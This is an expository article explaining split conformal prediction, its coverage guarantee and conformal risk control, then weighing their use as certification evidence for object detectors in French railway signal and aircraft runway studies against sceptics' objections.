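# Conformal prediction as evidence for certifying machine-learning systems

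## Prediction sets and how split conformal prediction guarantees their coverage

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a trained model's output into a set of possible answers. Under one assumption about the data, the set contains the true answer at least as often as the user specifies in advance. The set is a list of labels for a classifier and an interval for a model that estimates distance. For an object detector, it can be a box somewhat larger than the one the detector proposed. The method needs no access to the model's internals and makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, and its guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones. In *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, Nguyen, Barber and colleagues link current interest in the method to the spread of machine learning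 into safety-critical work such as medical diagnosis and autonomous vehicles.

### What a certifier lacks

Certification is a formal decision, usually by a body independent of the developer, that a product meets stated requirements. In safety-critical fields, the developer often supports the application with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. If the product contains a neural network that detects, for example, an obstacle 40 m ahead from camera images, much of that evidence has to come from measurement, because nobody can tell from the network's weights when it will be wrong.

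The obvious measurement is accuracy on a test set, but a figure such as 97% only describes past performance. It gives the certifier no margin to put around the 40 m, and using it to bound future errors requires a further argument about how much a lucky test sample might have overstated the detector's accuracy. Most detectors also attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each output. This score may not be a reliable probability, because the way a network computes it does not guarantee that detections scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

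Conformal prediction reverses the order of work. The developer first decides how often the answer may be wrong, and then widens the answer until it meets that rate. The widened answer is the *prediction set*: the labels, interval or enlarged box that the method returns in place of a single answer. *Coverage* is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The *miss rate*, written α, is the largest probability of failure that the developer will accept, so the guarantee takes the form

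P(the prediction set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The draft textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls this *marginal* coverage. It is an average over all inputs and all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, so coverage can still be poor on some kinds of input, such as night images.

Split conformal prediction uses a nonconformity score and a calibration set to decide how far to widen the model's answer. A *nonconformity score* is a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output. For a distance estimate, it is usually the size of the error in metres. The *calibration set* consists of labelled examples, kept out of training, that the developer uses to set the size of the prediction sets.

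The only assumption about the data is *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it. Images drawn at random without replacement from a finite archive also satisfy it, even though they are not independent, because each draw changes what is left. Exchangeability is therefore weaker than the independence that most of machine learning assumes. Real data may still violate it. For example, successive frames from one moving camera may not be exchangeable, since each frame resembles the one before.

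### Where the method came from

Conformal prediction grew out of work at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the 1990s. In a 1996 lecture there, reissued as *Machine learning* (Gammerman, 2025), Gammerman described transductive learning as "a new and very promising development". Transduction means reasoning directly from known examples to one new example, without stating a general rule. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), which first appeared in 1998, applied the idea to the support-vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a small part of the training data, the support vectors. The machine predicted well, but there was no practical way to estimate how far to trust a particular prediction.

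Their remedy was to fit the machine twice, once with the new point labelled as one class and once as the other. The new point must be a support vector in at least one of the two fits. Suppose that labelling a handwritten digit as "7" makes it a support vector, and that only 4% of the points in that fit are support vectors. If "7" is the correct label and all the points come independently from the same source, each point was equally likely to be a support vector, so the new one had only a 4% chance of being one. The other label, "2", is therefore given a confidence of 96%.

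Gammerman and colleagues tested this on postal digits, using 800 training examples and 100 test examples of the digits 2 and 7. An algorithm that chose the label with the highest confidence made 5 errors, while the ordinary support-vector machine made 1. They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and attached the new measure of confidence to them. People still use conformal prediction this way, with any model making the predictions and a separate procedure measuring the uncertainty.

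The version that practitioners mostly use now came a few years later. Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, credits it to 2002 papers by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who wanted to reduce the computation required. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer collected the theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, which had a much expanded second edition in 2022. According to Tibshirani (2022), in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman brought the subject to statisticians in 2013 and 2014, and many machine-learning researchers took it up after 2020. Vovk also shows that part of the modern guarantee follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions, which Samuel Wilks worked out in the early 1940s. A tolerance region contains a stated share of a population with a stated confidence.

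### Full and split conformal prediction

The 1998 procedure is a precursor of what is now called *full* conformal prediction. For each possible answer to a new input, the developer adds the input to the data with that answer as its provisional label and trains the model on the enlarged data. The developer then scores every example with that model and keeps the answer if the new example's score is not unusually large compared with the others. Because the model is trained on the new example in the same way as the old ones, overfitting affects all the scores alike.

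Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration, which is statistically efficient. But each new input requires one training run per candidate answer, and a distance has infinitely many candidate values. Shortcuts exist for a few simple models such as ridge regression, but Nguyen and colleagues call the full method computationally infeasible for deep neural networks.

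*Split* conformal prediction avoids the retraining by dividing the labelled data into two parts, one to train the model once and the other to serve as the calibration set. Older papers call this version "inductive" because, in the terms of *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, it first moves from the examples to a general rule and then from the rule to the new case. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for both training and calibration, which tends to make the prediction sets larger. Some methods are a compromise between full and split conformal prediction. Jackknife+, for instance, trains n models, each with one example left out. It wastes less data than splitting, but its guaranteed coverage drops from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

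Split conformal prediction needs less computation than the full method, and it is also practical for certification because it works on a finished model, however the developer trained it. The full method requires a training procedure that gives the same result whatever the order of the examples.

### The split procedure, step by step

Let n be the number of calibration examples. The procedure has four steps.

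1. Train the model on the training data and choose a nonconformity score. Both stay fixed from here on.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, using its true answer.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one ranked k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this score the threshold, q.
4. For a new input, return every candidate answer whose score is no higher than q.

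Take a model that estimates the distance to an obstacle, with the size of its error as the score. On nine calibration examples, errors of the following sizes came out, in metres and in order:

0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 3.5.

The developer accepts a miss rate of α = 0.2. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 2.0 m. When the model next reports an obstacle at 40 m, every distance within 2.0 m of that figure has a low enough score, so the prediction set is the interval from 38 to 42 m.

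A lower miss rate requires a higher rank. With α = 0.1, the same nine examples give k = 9 and a margin of 3.5 m. With α = 0.05, the formula gives k = 10, but there are only nine scores. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so the prediction set contains every possible distance and is valid but useless. A finite threshold needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, or 19 for a miss rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

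The same steps work for classification with a different score. A common choice is the negative of the network's probability for a label, so that an improbable label scores high. Suppose the calibration examples put the threshold at −0.08. If the network assigns a new image probabilities of 0.70 for "pedestrian", 0.22 for "cyclist" and 0.05 for "signpost", the prediction set is {pedestrian, cyclist}, since only those labels have a probability of 0.08 or more. The method still works if the network's confidence is badly inflated, because the developer compares it only with the same network's confidence on examples where the truth was known.

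Much of the literature describes the same set in terms of hypothesis tests. To test the hypothesis that a candidate y is the true answer, we count the calibration scores at least as large as y's score, add one, and divide by n + 1 to get a p-value. The prediction set contains every answer whose p-value exceeds α. In the distance example, a candidate of 43 m has a score of 3.0 m. One calibration error (3.5 m) is at least that large, so the p-value is 2/10, which does not exceed 0.2, and 43 m is excluded. A candidate of 42 m has a p-value of 3/10 and is included.

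### Why the coverage holds

The proof depends only on the ranks of the scores. If we knew the true answer for the new input, we could compute its score with the same fixed model. We would then have n + 1 scores, n from calibration and one from the new example.

If the examples are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the developer applied the same function to each. Every ordering of the n + 1 scores is then equally probable. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1).

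It remains to connect that rank with the prediction set. The set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no higher than q, the k-th smallest *calibration* score. If the new score ranks among the k smallest of all n + 1, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed q. If it ranks lower down the list, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and it does exceed q. So the event "the set contains the true answer" and the event "the new score is among the k smallest" are the same event, and

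coverage = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1).

Rounding (n+1)(1−α) up adds at least zero and less than one, so the coverage is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With the nine distance errors, the coverage is 8/10, the 80% that the developer asked for. With 999 calibration examples, the coverage exceeds the target by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Ties between scores never push coverage below the lower bound of 1 − α, because a new score equal to the threshold counts as covered. They can push coverage well above 1 − α, so the upper bound needs an additional term for the probability of a tie when scores take only a few distinct values. In the extreme case, every answer gets the same score, so all answers enter the set and coverage is 100%.

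The coverage guarantee fails without the "+1" in the formula for k. With ten calibration examples and α = 0.2, the eighth smallest score covers 80% of the calibration set, but by the rank argument a new example falls at or below that score only 8 times in 11, or about 73% of the time. The correct rank is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = 9, which gives about 82%.

The argument also shows why the calibration examples must stay out of training. A model has been fitted to its training examples, so its errors on them are usually smaller than on new data, and the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Tibshirani notes that intervals built from training errors will generally contain the true value less often than intended. Calibration data can also leak through model selection. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a developer has two trained models, keeps the one with the smaller error on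 the calibration set, and then calibrates it on that same set. The 1 − α guarantee no longer holds, even though neither model was trained on the calibration data. An auditor would therefore want to know what else the developer used the calibration set for.

### What a bad model does to the sets

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model, so a poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger prediction sets. Suppose the distance model is replaced by one whose errors are ten times as large: 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13, 16, 20 and 35 m. The rank k is still 8, so the margin becomes 20 m, and a reported distance of 40 m gives an interval from 20 to 60 m. The coverage is still 80%. A braking system could do very little with such a wide interval, but the width correctly reflects the model's inaccuracy.

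Tibshirani shows the effect in simulations that he ran with Lei and others. They fitted five kinds of regression model, including the lasso (a linear method that discards most inputs) and random forests, to 200 examples with 2,000 input variables each, and set the target coverage at 90%. They varied each model's tuning widely and repeated the exercise in three settings, including one with heavy-tailed errors and one where the noise level changed with the input. Coverage stayed almost exactly at 90% for every model and tuning, while the average interval length rose and fell with the model's test error. A bad model's intervals include many values that rarely occur, which makes them longer without reducing coverage. The simulated data were exchangeable by construction, so these results illustrate the theorem but do not test its assumption.

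For a given score without ties, coverage cannot exceed the target by more than 1/(n+1), so a wide interval does not come from an overly cautious calibration step. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that the intervals are no wider than the model's errors require.

Angelopoulos and colleagues regard the choice of score as the most important decision in practice. Using the plain error in metres gives every input the same margin, whether the obstacle is near and well lit or far away in rain. Dividing the error by an estimate of the typical error for that kind of input lets the margin vary. In an example Tibshirani presents, this change cut the average interval length from 1.247 to 1.105, with coverage of 89.7% before and 89.9% after. Conformalized quantile regression, another popular choice, starts from a model that predicts a lower and an upper limit, then uses the calibration set to move both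 limits outwards or inwards. All these scores have the same coverage guarantee, because the rank argument works for any fixed score.

### Coverage for one fixed calibration set

The proof averages over the random draw of both the new example and the calibration set. But a developer collects one calibration set, computes one threshold and ships it. If that set happened to contain unusually easy examples, the threshold will be too low for every input that follows. The certifier of a particular product wants to know how far that product's actual coverage may be from 1 − α.

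For independent calibration data and continuous scores, the distribution of coverage across calibration sets is known exactly. Once the threshold is fixed, coverage is the share of future scores at or below it. If each calibration score is replaced by the share of future scores below it, the resulting values behave like n independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of them. By a standard result, the k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, a bell-like curve confined to the range from 0 to 1. Its mean is k/(n+1), which recovers the marginal guarantee. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), so the spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

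For n = 999 and α = 0.05, k is 950 and the distribution is Beta(950, 50), which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About 8% of calibration sets of this size will leave the product with coverage below 94%. The standard deviation is about 2.2 points with 99 examples and about 0.2 with 9,999.

With only the nine distance errors for calibration, coverage follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 12 points. About one in five calibration sets of that size would produce a margin that covers fewer than 70% of future distances. The 80% guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, but with nine examples it gives very little assurance to someone who must rely on a single set.

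A developer who wants assurance about the one threshold used in the product can choose a higher rank. Vovk uses two numbers: an error rate, and a small probability δ that the calibration set was so unrepresentative that the true error rate is higher. For 999 examples, an error rate of 5% and δ = 5%, the exact binomial calculation sets the threshold at the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th. The developer can then say, with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, that this threshold misses at most 5% of the time, which is a stronger guarantee than the marginal one. A simpler formula in the same paper, which Vovk calls somewhat crude, gives the 989th score and therefore noticeably larger prediction sets.

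All of this requires independent data. If the data are only exchangeable, the marginal guarantee still holds, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the calibration scores need not converge to their true distribution, so a larger calibration set need not bring the coverage of one threshold closer to its target. The stronger guarantee is also specific to split conformal prediction. For full conformal prediction, the same textbook constructs a score for which, even with independent data, there is a probability of nearly α of drawing training data that make the prediction sets miss the true value every time. The construction is highly artificial, and ordinary scores may well behave better, but no general theorem rules the problem out.

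The binomial calculation resembles one used in ordinary testing. Suppose a developer runs a plain detector, with no prediction sets, on 999 independent held-out examples and finds 38 errors. By standard statistics, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%. The conformal threshold at rank 961 leaves exactly 38 of the 999 calibration scores above it, and it supports the same claim about misses. Vovk remarks on how similar the two guarantees are. The held-out test measures the detector's errors, so a detector with 80 errors fails the requirement. The conformal procedure instead lets the developer set how many scores fall above the threshold, and a weaker detector meets the requirement with wider intervals or longer lists of labels.

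## The case for using the guarantee as certification evidence

A group of researchers in French transport and aerospace thinks certifiers could use the conformal guarantee as evidence. Most work at or with SNCF (the French national railway), Airbus, Thales, the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, or ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse. In *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection*, Andéol and Masséna (2025) call conformal prediction "an ideal tool" for industry's growing certification needs.

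Supporters point out that split conformal prediction can leave a company's existing detector unchanged, which is useful because the detector is often a large pretrained network that nobody wants to rebuild. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, add that the method requires very little computation in service, which suits the computers on board a train.

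One alternative to conformal prediction is to bound a network's error mathematically, but *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes such bounds as often too loose for industrial requirements. Engineers can also train several networks and measure how much they disagree, or switch off parts of one network at random and measure how much its answer varies. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) objects that these techniques require extra computation or changes to training and provide no statistical guarantee.

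A conformal guarantee has the form of an engineering requirement, since the developer states the error rate in advance. It remains valid with only several hundred labelled images, which may be all that exists for one country's railway signals. The developer can also compare two detectors by how many pixels of margin each needs to meet that error rate.

The next component in the system can use the margin directly. In the landing system that Zouzou and colleagues study, a detector draws a box around the runway in a camera image, a second network looks for the runway's corners inside the box, and a third stage computes the aircraft's position from those corners. If the box cuts off part of the runway, corners go missing, and the position becomes unreliable with fewer than three. Boxes that contain the whole runway at a known rate are therefore more useful to the second network than boxes that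 merely overlap it well.

### How to enlarge a box

Florence de Grancey and colleagues published the basic method in 2022, applying it to pedestrians seen from a vehicle. A detector draws a rectangular box around each object, and the method moves the sides outwards so that the boxes contain the whole object at the chosen rate.

1. Run the detector on the calibration images and match its boxes to the true boxes that human annotators drew. A common criterion is *intersection over union*, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. True boxes without an adequate match drop out of the calculation.
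2. Give each matched pair four nonconformity scores, one per side. The score is the number of pixels by which the predicted side must move outwards to reach the true side, and it is negative if the predicted side is already outside.
3. For each side separately, sort the n scores and take the one ranked ⌈(n+1)(1 − α/4)⌉.
4. In service, move each side of every predicted box outwards by that side's threshold.

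Dividing α by four is a Bonferroni correction. An enlarged box fails if any of its four sides fails, and the probability that at least one of four events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each side fails at most 2.5% of the time, the box therefore fails at most 10% of the time. With 999 matched boxes and α = 0.1, each side gets the 975th smallest score instead of the 900th.

The correction is valid no matter how the errors on the four sides are related, but it is often too cautious. If all four sides tend to fail on the same objects, the box as a whole fails only slightly more than 2.5% of the time, so the margins are larger than necessary.

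The procedure above adds the same number of pixels to every box, so a distant object with a small box grows by a much larger factor than a near one. To avoid this, the developer can use a proportional margin, dividing each error by the width or height of the predicted box before sorting, then multiplying the threshold by the new box's width or height in service. De Grancey and colleagues preferred the fixed margin because a proportional one would put far too much space around a pedestrian close to the vehicle.

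### The first railway study

French high-speed lines send signals to a display in the driver's cab. Installing this equipment on secondary lines would cost too much, so drivers there must still read signals beside the track, and a camera system could help them. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,395 images from videos of 25 French lines, taken at least three seconds apart to reduce their dependence, with every visible signal marked by hand. The team calibrated on 700 images and tested on 395, with α = 0.1.

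The best detector, DiffusionDet, found signals fairly well, but its boxes entirely contained only 10.6% of the signals it found. Calibration raised this to 92.1% with fixed margins and 89.4% with proportional ones, close to the 90% target. The fixed margins were between 5 and 7 pixels, which is a lot for a small signal. A predicted box 20 pixels wide and 40 high becomes about 32 by 53, which doubles its area. Across the test images, the average box area grew by a factor of 2.9 with fixed margins and 2.3 with proportional ones.

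These percentages exclude every signal that the detector missed. The method enlarges predicted boxes, so Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot help when there is no box. They call it a "complementary tool for certification" and no substitute for careful training. For a train driver, an undetected red signal is presumably worse than a box that is two pixels short, so the guarantee applied to the less serious error.

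### Bounding an average loss

A different calibration rule, conformal risk control, can account for undetected objects. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It bounds an expected loss instead of a miss rate, where a loss is a number that measures how bad an error is. For detection, the loss might be the share of each true box's area that the enlarged boxes leave uncovered, averaged over the objects in an image. An undetected signal then counts as a loss of 1, and a box that cuts off a twentieth of its signal counts as 0.05.

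Let λ be the setting that controls the size of the prediction set, here the margin, and let L₁(λ), …, Lₙ(λ) be the losses on the n calibration images. Let B be the largest loss possible. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With B = 1 and α = 0.1, the losses on 99 calibration images may total at most 9. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 0.1, averaged as before over the new image and the calibration set.

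The proof resembles the earlier argument from ranks. If we also knew the new image's loss, we could choose the smallest margin at which the average of all n + 1 losses was at most α. Because the images are exchangeable, the new image's expected loss at that margin would be at most α. We do not know its loss, so the rule uses the worst possible value, B, and selects a margin at least as large as that one.

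The argument assumes the worst possible loss, so the loss must have an upper limit. The loss must also be monotone, meaning that it never rises as the prediction set grows, or the larger margin might do worse than the smaller one. The uncovered area meets both conditions. Intersection over union does not give a monotone loss, because a box that already contains its object scores worse as it expands.

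If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook. In the earlier distance example, with nine calibration errors and α = 0.2, the rule allows one miss, so the margin is again 2.0 m.

A bound on expected loss is easier to achieve than full containment, partly because it is a weaker guarantee. An average uncovered area of 10% could mean that every box leaves out a tenth of its object, or that the system misses one object in ten entirely and fully covers the rest. A certifier would have to ask which of these the system does.

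### What happened when undetected signals counted

In the second railway study, Andéol and colleagues tested both rules on a larger set of 3,414 images from 41 videos, again with α = 0.1. They compared three detectors, two of which they also retrained on railway images.

The first change replaced the Bonferroni correction with a single score, the largest of the four side errors, which needs only one threshold at the full α. For DiffusionDet with fixed margins, this lowered coverage from 96% to 92%, closer to the target. It also reduced the average "stretch", the square root of the ratio of the enlarged area to the original, from 1.88 to 1.53. These results still applied only to detected signals.

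The results changed when the loss covered every signal in an image. For two of the three detectors as originally trained, YOLOv5 and DETR, no margin, however large, satisfied the rule, because they returned no box on too many images that contained signals. Retraining made the target achievable, but the retrained YOLOv5 needed boxes with a stretch of 12 to 26, which are useless in practice. The same network had needed the smallest margins when only detected signals counted, because it proposed few boxes, placed them accurately, and was not penalised for the signals it missed.

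DiffusionDet did much better, and its results illustrate how much depends on the choice of loss:

| What the guarantee limits to 10% | Average stretch, fixed margin |
|---|---|
| Images where less than 75% of the signals are fully contained | 9.83 |
| Expected share of signals not fully contained | 3.22 |
| Expected share of signal area left uncovered | 1.56 |

The measured losses were close to the target for most of the detectors, though the retrained DETR had a loss of 12%. The team concluded that it was "improbable that conformal prediction alone can achieve sufficiently low-risk levels", and called for larger datasets, better detectors and methods designed for the task. So although the team was making the case for conformal evidence in 2023, it did not think a 10% error rate was good enough for a railway.

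### Calibrating more of the detector

A working detector proposes many boxes, discards those below a confidence threshold, and labels the rest. In the 2023 studies, the developer set the threshold by hand, and a poor choice could make the target impossible to meet. The sequential method that Andéol and colleagues proposed in 2025 calibrates the confidence threshold, the margin, and the list of possible labels.

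The margin depends on the confidence threshold, and the same calibration images determine both. Because those images helped choose the threshold, they are no longer interchangeable with a new image, and the usual proof fails. The method avoids this problem by computing two thresholds. The system in service uses the first, which assumes the worst possible loss on the new image. The developer calibrates the margin and the labels with the second, which assumes a loss of zero and therefore keeps the same boxes or fewer. If the new image's loss were known, the right threshold would lie between the two. Provided the losses are monotone, calibrating with fewer boxes than the system will have in service can only make the margins more cautious.

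In practice the losses are not quite monotone. Lowering the confidence threshold adds boxes, which can change how predicted boxes are matched to objects, and the new match may be worse. Replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more generous one restores the guarantee, but it can enlarge the prediction sets. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a milder one that adjusts only the average loss, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bounds how far the chosen setting moves when one example is left out.

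Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They limited the combined expected loss to 10%, split equally between location and labels. With the DETR detector and well-chosen settings, the measured combined loss was between 8% and 10%. The boxes had a stretch of about 1.06 when the location loss measured uncovered area, and about 1.58 when it measured the share of objects not fully contained. The label sets contained about one label on average.

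Those figures come from the best combinations among hundreds of runs. Many other combinations gave boxes as large as the image or label sets with dozens of members. With one common way of matching boxes to objects, the average stretch was 29 and the average label set had 47 members. A developer would have to choose a combination without looking at the calibration images.

The method also does not limit false alarms, and a train that detects a nonexistent signal could brake needlessly. Under the stricter of two confidence losses, the system kept an average of 26 boxes per image, and the guarantee does not cover how many of them correspond to real objects. Andéol and colleagues tried to control precision, the share of boxes that are correct, but precision is so far from monotone that the repair for non-monotone losses generally fails.

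### Runway detection

The 2025 runway study by Zouzou and colleagues reused the box method with its Bonferroni correction on LARD, a public collection of runway images seen from an approaching aircraft, each with one marked runway. The team fine-tuned two compact detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images. The conformal experiments used 20% of the 2,315-image test set, which mixed synthetic and real images. The allowed miss rate was α = 0.3, so the enlarged box had to contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time.

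The study used two measures of detection quality. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure, summarises how many runways a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct if its intersection over union with the runway is at least 0.5. Conformal mAP, which Zouzou and colleagues introduced, also requires the box to contain the entire runway.

| Detector and margin | Coverage (%) | Average margin per side (pixels) | mAP (%) | Conformal mAP (%) |
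|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | – | – | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1 | 8.8 | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9 | 12.2 | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, none | – | – | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7 | 7.0 | 95.1 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9 | 9.9 | 96.7 | 52.7 |

All four versions met the 70% target. Zouzou and colleagues attribute the excess coverage to the Bonferroni correction, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. With α = 0.3, the correction allows each side to fail 7.5% of the time. If the four sides failed independently, the whole box would succeed 0.925⁴ of the time, or about 73%, which is slightly below the measured coverage.

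The margins were small relative to the boxes, whose sides were typically about 190 to 200 pixels long after enlargement. Ordinary mAP fell by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points because some enlarged boxes no longer overlapped their runway closely enough to count as correct detections.

The rise in conformal mAP from about 1% to between 53% and 57% is the most striking result, but the score understates how many boxes contained the whole runway, both before and after enlargement. A box that cuts off a corner of the runway counts against the detector twice, once as a wrong detection and once as a runway not found. If containment is unrelated to the detector's confidence, the score is roughly the square of the share of boxes that contain their runway. On that estimate, about one box in ten contained the whole runway before enlargement and about three in four did afterwards. The original boxes were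 also close to containing the whole runway. When Zouzou and colleagues averaged the score over containment requirements from 80% to 100% of the runway, the unmodified detectors scored 47% and 52%, and the enlarged boxes scored 81% to 82%.

These results are good evidence that a simple calibration step can make an accurate detector much more useful to the component that follows it, but much weaker evidence that the detector is fit to guide a landing. The target permits 30% misses, and even the best version left part of the runway outside the box in nearly a quarter of cases. A lower miss rate would require larger margins than the 7 to 12 pixels reported here, and the error rates required for safety are far below any that these studies tested.

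The guarantee also covers only boxes that the team had matched to a runway. It puts no limit on how often a detector will miss a runway entirely. Both detectors seem to have found nearly every runway in this collection, given their high mAP, but that is an ordinary test result and not part of the guarantee. Because each image had only one marked runway, the study could not examine airports with parallel runways, where enlarged boxes might overlap.

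Zouzou and colleagues state that the guarantee relies on calibration data that match the test conditions. Their test set mixes real and synthetic images, and the reported coverage of 74% to 77% is an average over both. In service, the detectors would process only real images of runways, so coverage could be lower if they make larger errors on real images than on synthetic ones, which they were trained on.

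## The case that coverage is not what safety depends on

Sceptics accept the coverage theorem but doubt that it helps someone who has to make a safe decision. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out much of this case in a series of blog posts in early 2024. Jessica Hullman and John Cherian each replied in detail. Hullman, in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, accepts the limitations Recht lists but thinks prediction sets may still help people decide. Cherian, in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, works out how much the guarantee adds to an ordinary measurement on held-out data.

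### One decision and a guarantee about many

The guarantee concerns how often a procedure succeeds over many inputs and calibration sets, but someone making a single decision wants to know whether the prediction set in front of them contains the true answer. Recht, quoted by Hullman, objects that conformal guarantees conflate "the probability the algorithm is correct with the probability the prediction is correct".

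Suppose a distance estimator ignores the camera and chooses its output at random. With probability 95% it returns the set of all possible distances, and otherwise it returns the empty set. Its coverage is exactly 95%, yet anyone who receives one of its sets can tell whether it contains the true distance.

Ordinary methods can have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a classifier returns a single label for 500 of 1,000 images and a long list for the rest. If every long list contains the true label, 50 of the single labels can be wrong and coverage is still 95%. Only 90% of the single labels are then right, although a user could easily take them for the safest cases. A commenter on Hullman's post raised this risk, and Hullman replied that a system might withhold very small sets.

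Cherian left the question of individual cases for a later post. Hullman concedes that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data, but she thinks Recht overlooks methods that provide coverage for each label or approximate coverage for individual cases. In a later post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, she faults a commentary in *Nature Medicine* for recommending conformal prediction as a source of "personalized" uncertainty, which it cannot provide in the strict sense. She also faults some critics for dismissing every conformal method because of the simplest one's limitations.

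Recht's objection therefore holds against anyone who reads 95% as the probability that one particular set is right. It is weaker against a certifier, who approves a product that will make many predictions and so naturally asks about long-run frequency. The certifier still has to ask whether the product often fails on some kind of input, even if its average is acceptable.

### What calibration adds to a held-out error rate

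A developer who had never heard of conformal prediction might hold out some examples, sort the model's errors on them, and use the 90th percentile as a margin. Cherian shows that split conformal prediction differs from this only in using a slightly higher rank in the sorted list.

With 100 held-out examples, the number in Cherian's simulation, and a target miss rate of 10%, the simple approach uses the 90th smallest error, which gives an average coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. The conformal formula uses the 91st, which gives 90.1%. But coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, three times the size of the correction. With 10,000 examples, the correction shrinks to 0.01 points and the standard deviation to 0.3. Cherian concludes that conformal prediction removes a small bias from the estimated margin, and that the important steps are holding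 data out and choosing a good score. Developers held data out long before conformal prediction existed, so this conclusion supports much of the sceptics' case.

The correction matters more when the developer wants a low miss rate and has few examples. With 100 examples and a target miss rate of 1%, the simple approach uses the 99th smallest error and misses 2 times in 101 on average, about twice the rate the specification allows. The conformal formula uses the largest error and misses once in 101 on average. Safety requirements usually call for low miss rates, so the correction is a real advantage, though a careful statistician could derive the same correction without the conformal terminology.

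Recht also complains that the guarantee averages over calibration sets that the developer never collected. For split conformal prediction with independent data, there is a fairly good answer. Duchi proves in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* that, with high probability, coverage is close to the target for the calibration data actually drawn, and the Beta distribution gives the exact spread. With a miss rate of 5% and a thousand examples, the spread is under one percentage point. The same spread would be a serious problem at much lower miss rates.

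### What a very low miss rate costs

The railway and runway studies used miss rates of 10% and 30%. If a certifier instead asks for α = 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 10,000 inputs, a finite threshold requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest calibration score.

This threshold is too low if the calibration set happens to contain none of the worst 0.01% of cases. Each independent example avoids those cases with probability 0.9999, so all 9,999 avoid them with probability

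0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37.

A developer who collects the minimum therefore has a 37% chance of shipping a product that misses more often than one time in 10,000. The marginal guarantee still holds because it averages over all possible calibration sets, and others give thresholds more conservative than necessary, but the developer has only one set.

To cut this probability to 5%, the developer needs 0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires about 30,000 examples, and must keep the largest score as the threshold. With 29,999 examples, the usual formula selects the third largest score, and the chance of falling short is about 42%, slightly worse than before. The extra data therefore reduces this chance only if the developer accepts larger prediction sets than the usual formula would give.

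These numbers are large compared with those in the studies so far. Andéol and colleagues used 2,500 calibration images in their COCO experiment, so no finite threshold from that set could support a miss rate below about 4 in 10,000. The arithmetic also holds only if the examples are independent, and 30,000 frames from a few journeys would contain much less information than 30,000 separate encounters with a signal.

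Label quality also becomes a problem, because when the threshold is the single worst score among tens of thousands, one mislabelled image can determine it. The mistake would usually make the sets larger rather than less safe, but they might become too large to use.

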